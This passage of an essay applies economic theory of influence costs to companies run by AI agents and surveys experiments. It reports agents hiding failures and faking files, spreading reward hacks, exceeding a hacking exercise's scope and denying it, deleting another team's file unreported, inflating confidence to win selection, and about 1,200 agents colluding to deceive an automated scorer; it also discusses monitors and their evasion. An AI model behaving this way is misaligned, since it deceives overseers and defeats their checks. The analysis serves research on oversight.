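The tasks also exaggerate how often such failures would occur in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the experimenters kept only those that agents almost always got wrong before talking. A company could also tell its agents that they hold different information. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which did better than most in the test, date from 2025.

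A second group of experiments compares ways of organizing a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a single agent against four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program combined their results. In decentralized teams they talked to one another, in centralized teams they reported to a coordinating agent, and in hybrid teams they did both. The experiment covered 260 combinations of task, team and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every combination got the same instructions, tools and total computing, so larger teams had no advantage in resources.

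The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a centralized team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. The percentages are relative, so if a single agent solved 30 percent of the problems, the team would solve about 54 percent. Decentralized teams did 9.2 percent better than a single agent on web browsing, where it helps to search in several directions at once. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

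Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the overhead of coordination. A single agent can see its whole history, but a team has to compress that history into messages, which omit information and use computation that could have gone into the work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the problems, because there was little left to gain and the overhead stayed the same. The researchers' statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, but it predicted the best form of organization in 87 percent of held-out test cases.

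These results count against the expectation that a firm of AI copies would coordinate almost perfectly, at least with the models tested. Patel might answer that his copies would exchange internal representations instead of words. That could greatly reduce what teams lose to coordination, but none of the teams in the experiment worked that way. The results fit better with his picture of a firm run as a single mind, since one agent outperformed the teams on tasks whose parts all depended on one another. Such a firm would still have to divide up any work too large for one agent.

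When agents worked independently, errors in their work multiplied 17.2-fold on the way to the final result, because nobody checked them. With a coordinator, errors multiplied 4.4-fold, because it checked each agent's work before passing it on. The agents all had the same task, so the coordinator had no disputes to settle or lobbying to resist. Even an organization without internal politics therefore has a reason to have someone at the center checking the work.

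## How local objectives could bring influence costs back among AI subunits

The agents in those experiments all had the same task, so none of them had anything to lobby for. A company could easily give its agents different tasks. Suppose the pump and valve company runs two copies of one AI model and tells one to grow the pump division and the other to grow the valve division. The copies differ only in their instructions, but each now has a reason to lobby for its own division to get the $10 million.

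Two copies of a model with the same dispositions can still pursue different ends. Two copies of a loyal lawyer would argue against each other if opposing clients hired them. Similarly, an instruction to finish "your" task gives each copy a different goal, because "your" refers to something different for each one.

### Where different goals would come from

Developers can also give AI subunits different objectives during training, by scoring one model on pump sales and another on valve sales. Rohin Shah raised this possibility in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. He thought Dai's argument would probably fail for a collection of AI services, each optimized for one task, because their interests would conflict. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to push companies from specialized services towards a single general system.

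Some agents will have different goals because they work for different people. A company may buy its purchasing agent from one vendor and its planning agent from another, and both may deal constantly with customers' agents. The company's instructions will not make a customer's agent pursue the company's profit.

Copies with the same goal can also come to disagree because they remember different things. Starting a fresh copy doesn't prevent this if it inherits the old one's notes, which after a year might be full of complaints about delayed pump orders and arguments for more pump funding.

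An agent with a local goal doesn't always have a stake in what the center decides. If it does what it can with its budget and then stops, it has no reason to ask for more. It lobbies the center for a larger budget only if it treats the current one as an obstacle to overcome in finishing its task.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an invented example of two agents that treat each other as obstacles. A retailer tells one agent to keep products in stock and another to keep cash from getting tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of spare inventory, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order "critical". The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets,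 but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profit.

Marking every order "critical" is slanted reporting, and the approval rule that defends against it also slows down honest orders. Neither agent has a career or a salary to protect. They conflict because the retailer made each of them responsible for only half of its problem.

### Why anyone would score agents separately

The retailer could have scored both agents on total profit, but then it would have faced the credit assignment problem: working out how much each agent contributed to the joint result.

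Suppose 100 agents work for a company, and their results vary independently and by the same amount. Each agent then accounts for only 1 percent of the variance in the total. To tell from the total whether a change in one agent's behavior helped, a developer would need about 100 times as many trials as with a score for that agent alone.

The agent's own score is clearer but leaves out the agent's effects on everyone else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent did well by the measure of space freed, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

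A compromise is to credit each agent with the difference between the actual result and the result without that agent. This works only if the result without the agent is estimated correctly. Suppose a coordinator can follow up two of three leads, whose chances of being useful are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The agent with the weakest lead claims a chance of 0.7, so the coordinator follows its lead instead of the 0.6 one. If the developer simply deletes that agent's lead from the result, the expected number of useful leads falls from 1.3 to 0.8, and the agent gets credit for 0.5. But without the agent, the coordinator would have followed the 0.6 lead and the expected number would have been 1.4, so the agent's real contribution was −0.1.

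In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting in a simulation where six specialists diagnosed database faults and a coordinator could pursue two of the diagnoses. When agents were credited by simple deletion, the coordinator picked the pair it would have picked from honest reports only 19.3 percent of the time. It picked that pair every time under a fuller scheme that reduced each agent's credit for what it displaced and also scored the accuracy of its claims. Unlike a simulation, which can recompute the result without an agent, a company can't rerun last year's sales without its pump division.

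### Narrow incentives and the conflicts they create

Human organizations face the same choice when they set pay. Most models of internal conflict assume that managers are biased towards their own units. *Organizing for Synergies* (Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, 2010) instead derives this bias from the company's decisions about pay.

Suppose the pump and valve company merges its two workshops into one plant under a single manufacturing manager, who can then standardize the castings. Standardizing saves an amount equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, but it costs each division $20,000 in sales because the products suit their markets less well. The company gains only when the saving exceeds $40,000.

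If the manager's pay depends only on manufacturing costs, he always standardizes, and the company loses $8,000 on average compared with the best decisions. If sales count half as much as costs in his pay, he standardizes whenever the saving exceeds $20,000, and the average loss falls to $2,000. Equal weights would remove the loss, but then his pay would vary with two markets he doesn't control, and the company would have to pay him more to accept the risk.

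Dessein and colleagues show that the best contract is a compromise. It gives the manufacturing manager some stake in sales, which weakens his incentive to work hard, yet he still favors standardization too much. Removing the remaining conflict would cost the firm more than it saves.

Narrow pay also damages communication. If only the division heads know how much standardizing would hurt their sales, and they are paid on sales, they will exaggerate the harm. The company can make them more credible by giving them a share of the savings, but it then has to weaken their reward for selling. Giving each head a veto protects the divisions but blocks some good decisions. If standardizing would save $90,000 but cost the pump division $35,000 and the valve division $5,000, the pump head will veto it, even though the company would gain $50,000 overall.

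Dessein and colleagues mention the merger of AOL and Time Warner, which was supposed to profit from selling advertising across all the combined company's media. Advertising executives in the divisions thought they could get better deals by themselves, and they thwarted the plan.

Much of this reasoning fails for AI agents. They don't need a bonus to work, and nobody has to compensate them for uncertain pay. A company could tell every agent to pursue total profit without paying more in wages.

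Training brings back part of the problem, because a narrow score is a cleaner signal than total profit. A developer who trains agents on total profit therefore needs more trials and more computing. Like the manager's extra pay, this is an expense that a developer may accept some conflict to avoid. But the developer bears it only during training, and can avoid most of it by training one general model on many kinds of work and then telling each copy to serve the whole company.

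The other obstacle is that broad objectives are vague. "Maximize the company's profit" gives little guidance to an agent that has to fix a spreadsheet, and nobody can easily check whether the agent succeeded. People will keep assigning narrow tasks because they are easier to explain and verify. Narrow objectives for AI agents therefore seem more convenient than necessary, but companies may adopt them without considering the drawbacks.

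### Small disagreements over many decisions

AI agents that mostly share a goal might disagree far less than human managers do. But in Powell's formula, lobbying effort is N × Δ × α × φ, where N is the number of decisions, Δ is the disagreement over each, α is the lobbying party's concern and φ is the weight on the evidence. Powell had two decisions in mind, so extending the formula to more is only an illustration, but it shows why a small Δ may not keep effort low when N is large.

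With α at 1 and φ at 0.5, a disagreement of 1 over two decisions led Rob to an effort of 1. An AI subunit that disagrees with the center by only 0.1 would exert the same effort if the center based 20 decisions on one demand forecast that the subunit could slant, since 20 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.

| | Disagreement of 1 over 2 decisions | Disagreement of 0.1 over 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on influence | 1 | 1 |
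| Work lost to that effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss to the lobbying party from decisions it dislikes | 1 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, the fight costs five times as much as what the parties are fighting over. The ratio is N × α × φ², so it grows with the number of decisions that rest on the same evidence and doesn't depend on the size of the disagreement. If AI lets headquarters make more decisions centrally, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, N could rise while Δ falls.

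This result depends heavily on all 20 decisions using the same forecast. If each decision had its own evidence, an hour spent slanting one report would move only one decision, and the subunit's total effort would fall to 0.05. A company of AI agents should therefore be wary of using a single score to determine everything from computing time to staffing.

More work is lost when slanting is easier. Suppose an amount of slant x takes c × x²/2 of work instead of x²/2. The subunit then chooses a slant of N × Δ × α × φ / c, and the work lost becomes (N × Δ × α × φ)² / 2c. If c falls to a tenth, the subunit slants ten times as much and the total loss rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. An AI agent can write a persuasive report in seconds, so its c may be very low. As c approaches zero, the slant grows without limit, and the center faces the same problem it had with the pump head, who lost nothing by exaggerating.

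That leaves α and φ. A center that is made of software, or that manages software, can reduce both in ways no human boss can.

### Reading the records

A closed-door policy lowers φ by discarding information. If the center can read what a subunit did instead of what it reported, it can lower φ for the report to zero without losing the information. AI agents usually leave a log of every action, which a human boss doesn't have for her division head.

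In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) define an agent as deceiving its user when its final report indicates more success than its log does. For example, if a tool for reading files is broken, an agent might answer as though it had read the file, even though the log shows that the attempt failed.

The volume of work AI agents produce limits how closely people can monitor them. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on one internal Anthropic platform at any one time in August 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic employees have started building tools to monitor the agents.

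A company can use an AI monitor to read its agents' records. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one to look for cheating in its tests, and gave it the full sequence of each model's reasoning and actions. AISI refined the monitor several times but still treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If a company relies on such a monitor, its agents could also try to persuade the monitor.

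The center could instead check a random sample of claims and make the penalties large. Suppose a false claim wins an agent something worth 4, and the center checks one claim in ten. A penalty of more than 40 then makes the claim unprofitable on average. An employee would demand a lot of extra pay to accept that risk, but an AI agent wouldn't. Zhou and colleagues prove that random checks preserve the incentive to be honest if agents care only about the average. But when one claim in ten was checked, the payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full checking, and in about half of all rounds nobody was checked. If a developer uses those payments in training, the noise slows learning and brings back the credit-assignment problem.

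The center can also learn little about the future from records. The pump agent's log may show every customer it contacted, but the center wants to know how many pumps those customers will buy. If the agent claims to be 80 percent confident of a large order and the order never comes, the center can't tell from the log whether the agent exaggerated or was unlucky.

### Committing through code

The firm in the promotion example wanted to ignore credentials but couldn't resist looking at them. A program avoids this problem if it never loads the credentials. A company could publish the code that divides its budget. Every subunit could then check what the program takes into account, and lobbying about anything else would be pointless.

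Some evidence suggests that AI agents respond to such rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that assign places according to participants' stated preferences, much as some cities assign pupils to schools. One of these, the Boston mechanism, fills first choices first, so a participant who honestly ranks a popular place first may lose the second choice as well. The agents misreported their preferences under this mechanism when they had enough information to see how it would help. They mostly told the truth under two procedures in which lying can't help.

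But code commits a company to whatever rule the programmer wrote, even a bad one. A program that always funds the two most confident proposals keeps its commitment, but it gives everyone a reason to sound confident. Some rules do reward honesty, but they need accurate inputs. The scheme of Zhou and colleagues cancels out what an agent gains from being chosen, which requires knowing the size of that gain. In simulations, when the estimate of the gain was off by 5 percent, the scheme made the selection that honest reports would have produced only 46.5 percent of the time.

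Fixed rules also ignore anything the programmer didn't foresee, just as managers who refuse to hear from employees miss useful information. If the company keeps the right to change the program when something unforeseen happens, the agents, or the people who speak for them, can lobby whoever holds that right. If the company puts a language model in charge so that the model can use judgment, the company has given up its commitment to fixed rules altogether.

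### Rerunning and replacing a unit

If a company has saved an AI agent's state, it can ask two copies the same question, telling one that the answer will decide its budget and the other that nothing depends on it. The difference between the answers is an estimate of how much the agent slants its answer when its budget is at stake, and the second copy's answer may be usable as it stands. A boss can't do the same with the human head of a pump division, because he would remember being asked the first time.

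This could greatly reduce influence costs, because it removes the agent's stake in the answer but keeps its knowledge. It stops working if the agent can tell that its answer to the harmless-looking question will be used anyway. An agent that has absorbed a year of arguments for pumps may also slant its answer when nothing is at stake, and both copies would then be wrong by the same amount.

Replacing a unit with a fresh copy doesn't change its goal if the instructions stay the same. The copy may also pick up old habits from its teammates' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent also cheated, while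 agents working alone rarely did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

The habit carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A company that removes a bad agent but keeps the shared files may therefore lead its successor to cheat too. Wiping the files would prevent this, but the successor would also lose any useful information in them.

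### What AI agents have done so far

AI agents have misreported or cheated in many recent studies, but most of those studies involve no influence activity. An agent can be wrong, hide a failure out of habit or break a rule to finish a job without trying to sway anyone's decision.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. The tasks involved no rival or budget, and nobody encouraged the agents to lie. When the agents couldn't open the file they needed, Kimi-K2 failed to mention it in 97.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate on that task, in 27.5 percent. Some agents wrote a fake file and presented it as the download. Asking them not to do such things helped only a little, and strict output formats made the problem worse. The format result suggests that many of these agents were filling in a required format that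 left no place to report failure, rather than lobbying. Even so, a center that relies on such reports would be misinformed.

The British tests in July 2026 looked for agents that went outside the permitted scope of a hacking exercise or broke its rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit to the violations when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either.

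In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary work, for each of 20 models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 percent. Faisal reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are rough because the test has only 25 scenarios, and the plausible range for a model measured at 4.1 percent runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models. A company's choice of model could therefore affect the honesty of its reports more than any part of its organizational structure does.

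Agents can also cooperate against whoever judges them. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a security test. This comes closer to influence, since the agents were trying to get a better verdict from an evaluator. It also weakens the hope that rival agents will expose each other, because these agents shared an interest in fooling the scorer.

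*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list, contains 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The list shows that agents sometimes do this, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

### The nearest thing to a test of influence

Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing influence directly. Six agents answered 200 web-search questions, and a coordinator passed on the two answers whose agents reported the highest confidence. The researchers held each agent's answer, evidence and original confidence fixed, then asked for its confidence again. In one condition they told the agents they would be rewarded for being selected, and in a neutral condition they offered no reward.

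The prospect of selection raised the agents' reported confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could pass the cutoff by exaggerating, 95.8 percent did. Error can't explain the rise, because the agents' answers hadn't changed and the neutral condition accounts for ordinary variation between reports.

Rewarding accuracy as well reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. This is because, when the penalty is the square of the error, an agent that overstates its confidence by 0.1 loses only 0.01, while being one of the two chosen may be worth much more.

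Compensation worked. When the experimenters offset the gain from being selected and gave the agents a tool showing what each possible report would pay, only about 1 or 2 percent crossed the cutoff. AI agents don't mind payments that vary, so a remedy that is too expensive for a human firm may be practical for a firm of agents, provided somebody can measure what each decision is worth to them.

The experiment has limits as a test of Milgrom and Roberts's account. The experimenters told the agents what selection was worth, so it's unclear whether an agent given only its own task would behave the same way. The coordinator followed a fixed rule and couldn't discount the claims the way Lena discounted Rob's survey. Inflating a number also takes no effort, so the experiment measures distortion but not wasted effort.

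Other experiments with a central resource leave out persuasion. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for a fixed resource that a formula divided in proportion to their bids. Agents can bid selfishly in such a game, but they have no one to persuade, because the formula leaves no discretion over the allocation.

Biased judging is a separate problem. A center built from the same model as one of its subunits might prefer that subunit's proposals because they resemble what it would have written itself. That would misdirect the budget even if no subunit tried to influence the decision, much as a chief executive may favor an old colleague who never asked for special treatment.

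In the clearest cases of successful lobbying of AI agents, people do the lobbying. In Project Vend, Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a small shop, where customers pressed it for discounts, and later placed an AI manager over it. Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shop agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent had discretion, and the customers had a stake in how it used that discretion. Adding a manager helps only if the manager is harder to persuade, which isn't guaranteed when both are language models.

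Pressure doesn't always work. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents played auditors who had already estimated a balance in a company's accounts. A career inducement made them less willing to revise the estimate, and they named it as a threat to their independence. Their role was very different from the shop agent's, and it comes with a well-known rule against this kind of offer. A budget agent has no such rule to put it on guard when it hears a plausible case for more pumps.

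None of these studies tests the whole argument. A direct test would give copies of one model different tasks and let a central agent divide a computing budget among them at its discretion. In a comparison group, a fixed rule would divide the budget before the copies started work. The experimenters would then measure how much work the copies diverted from their tasks to arguing for a larger share, and check whether the central agent's decisions improved results enough to make up for it.
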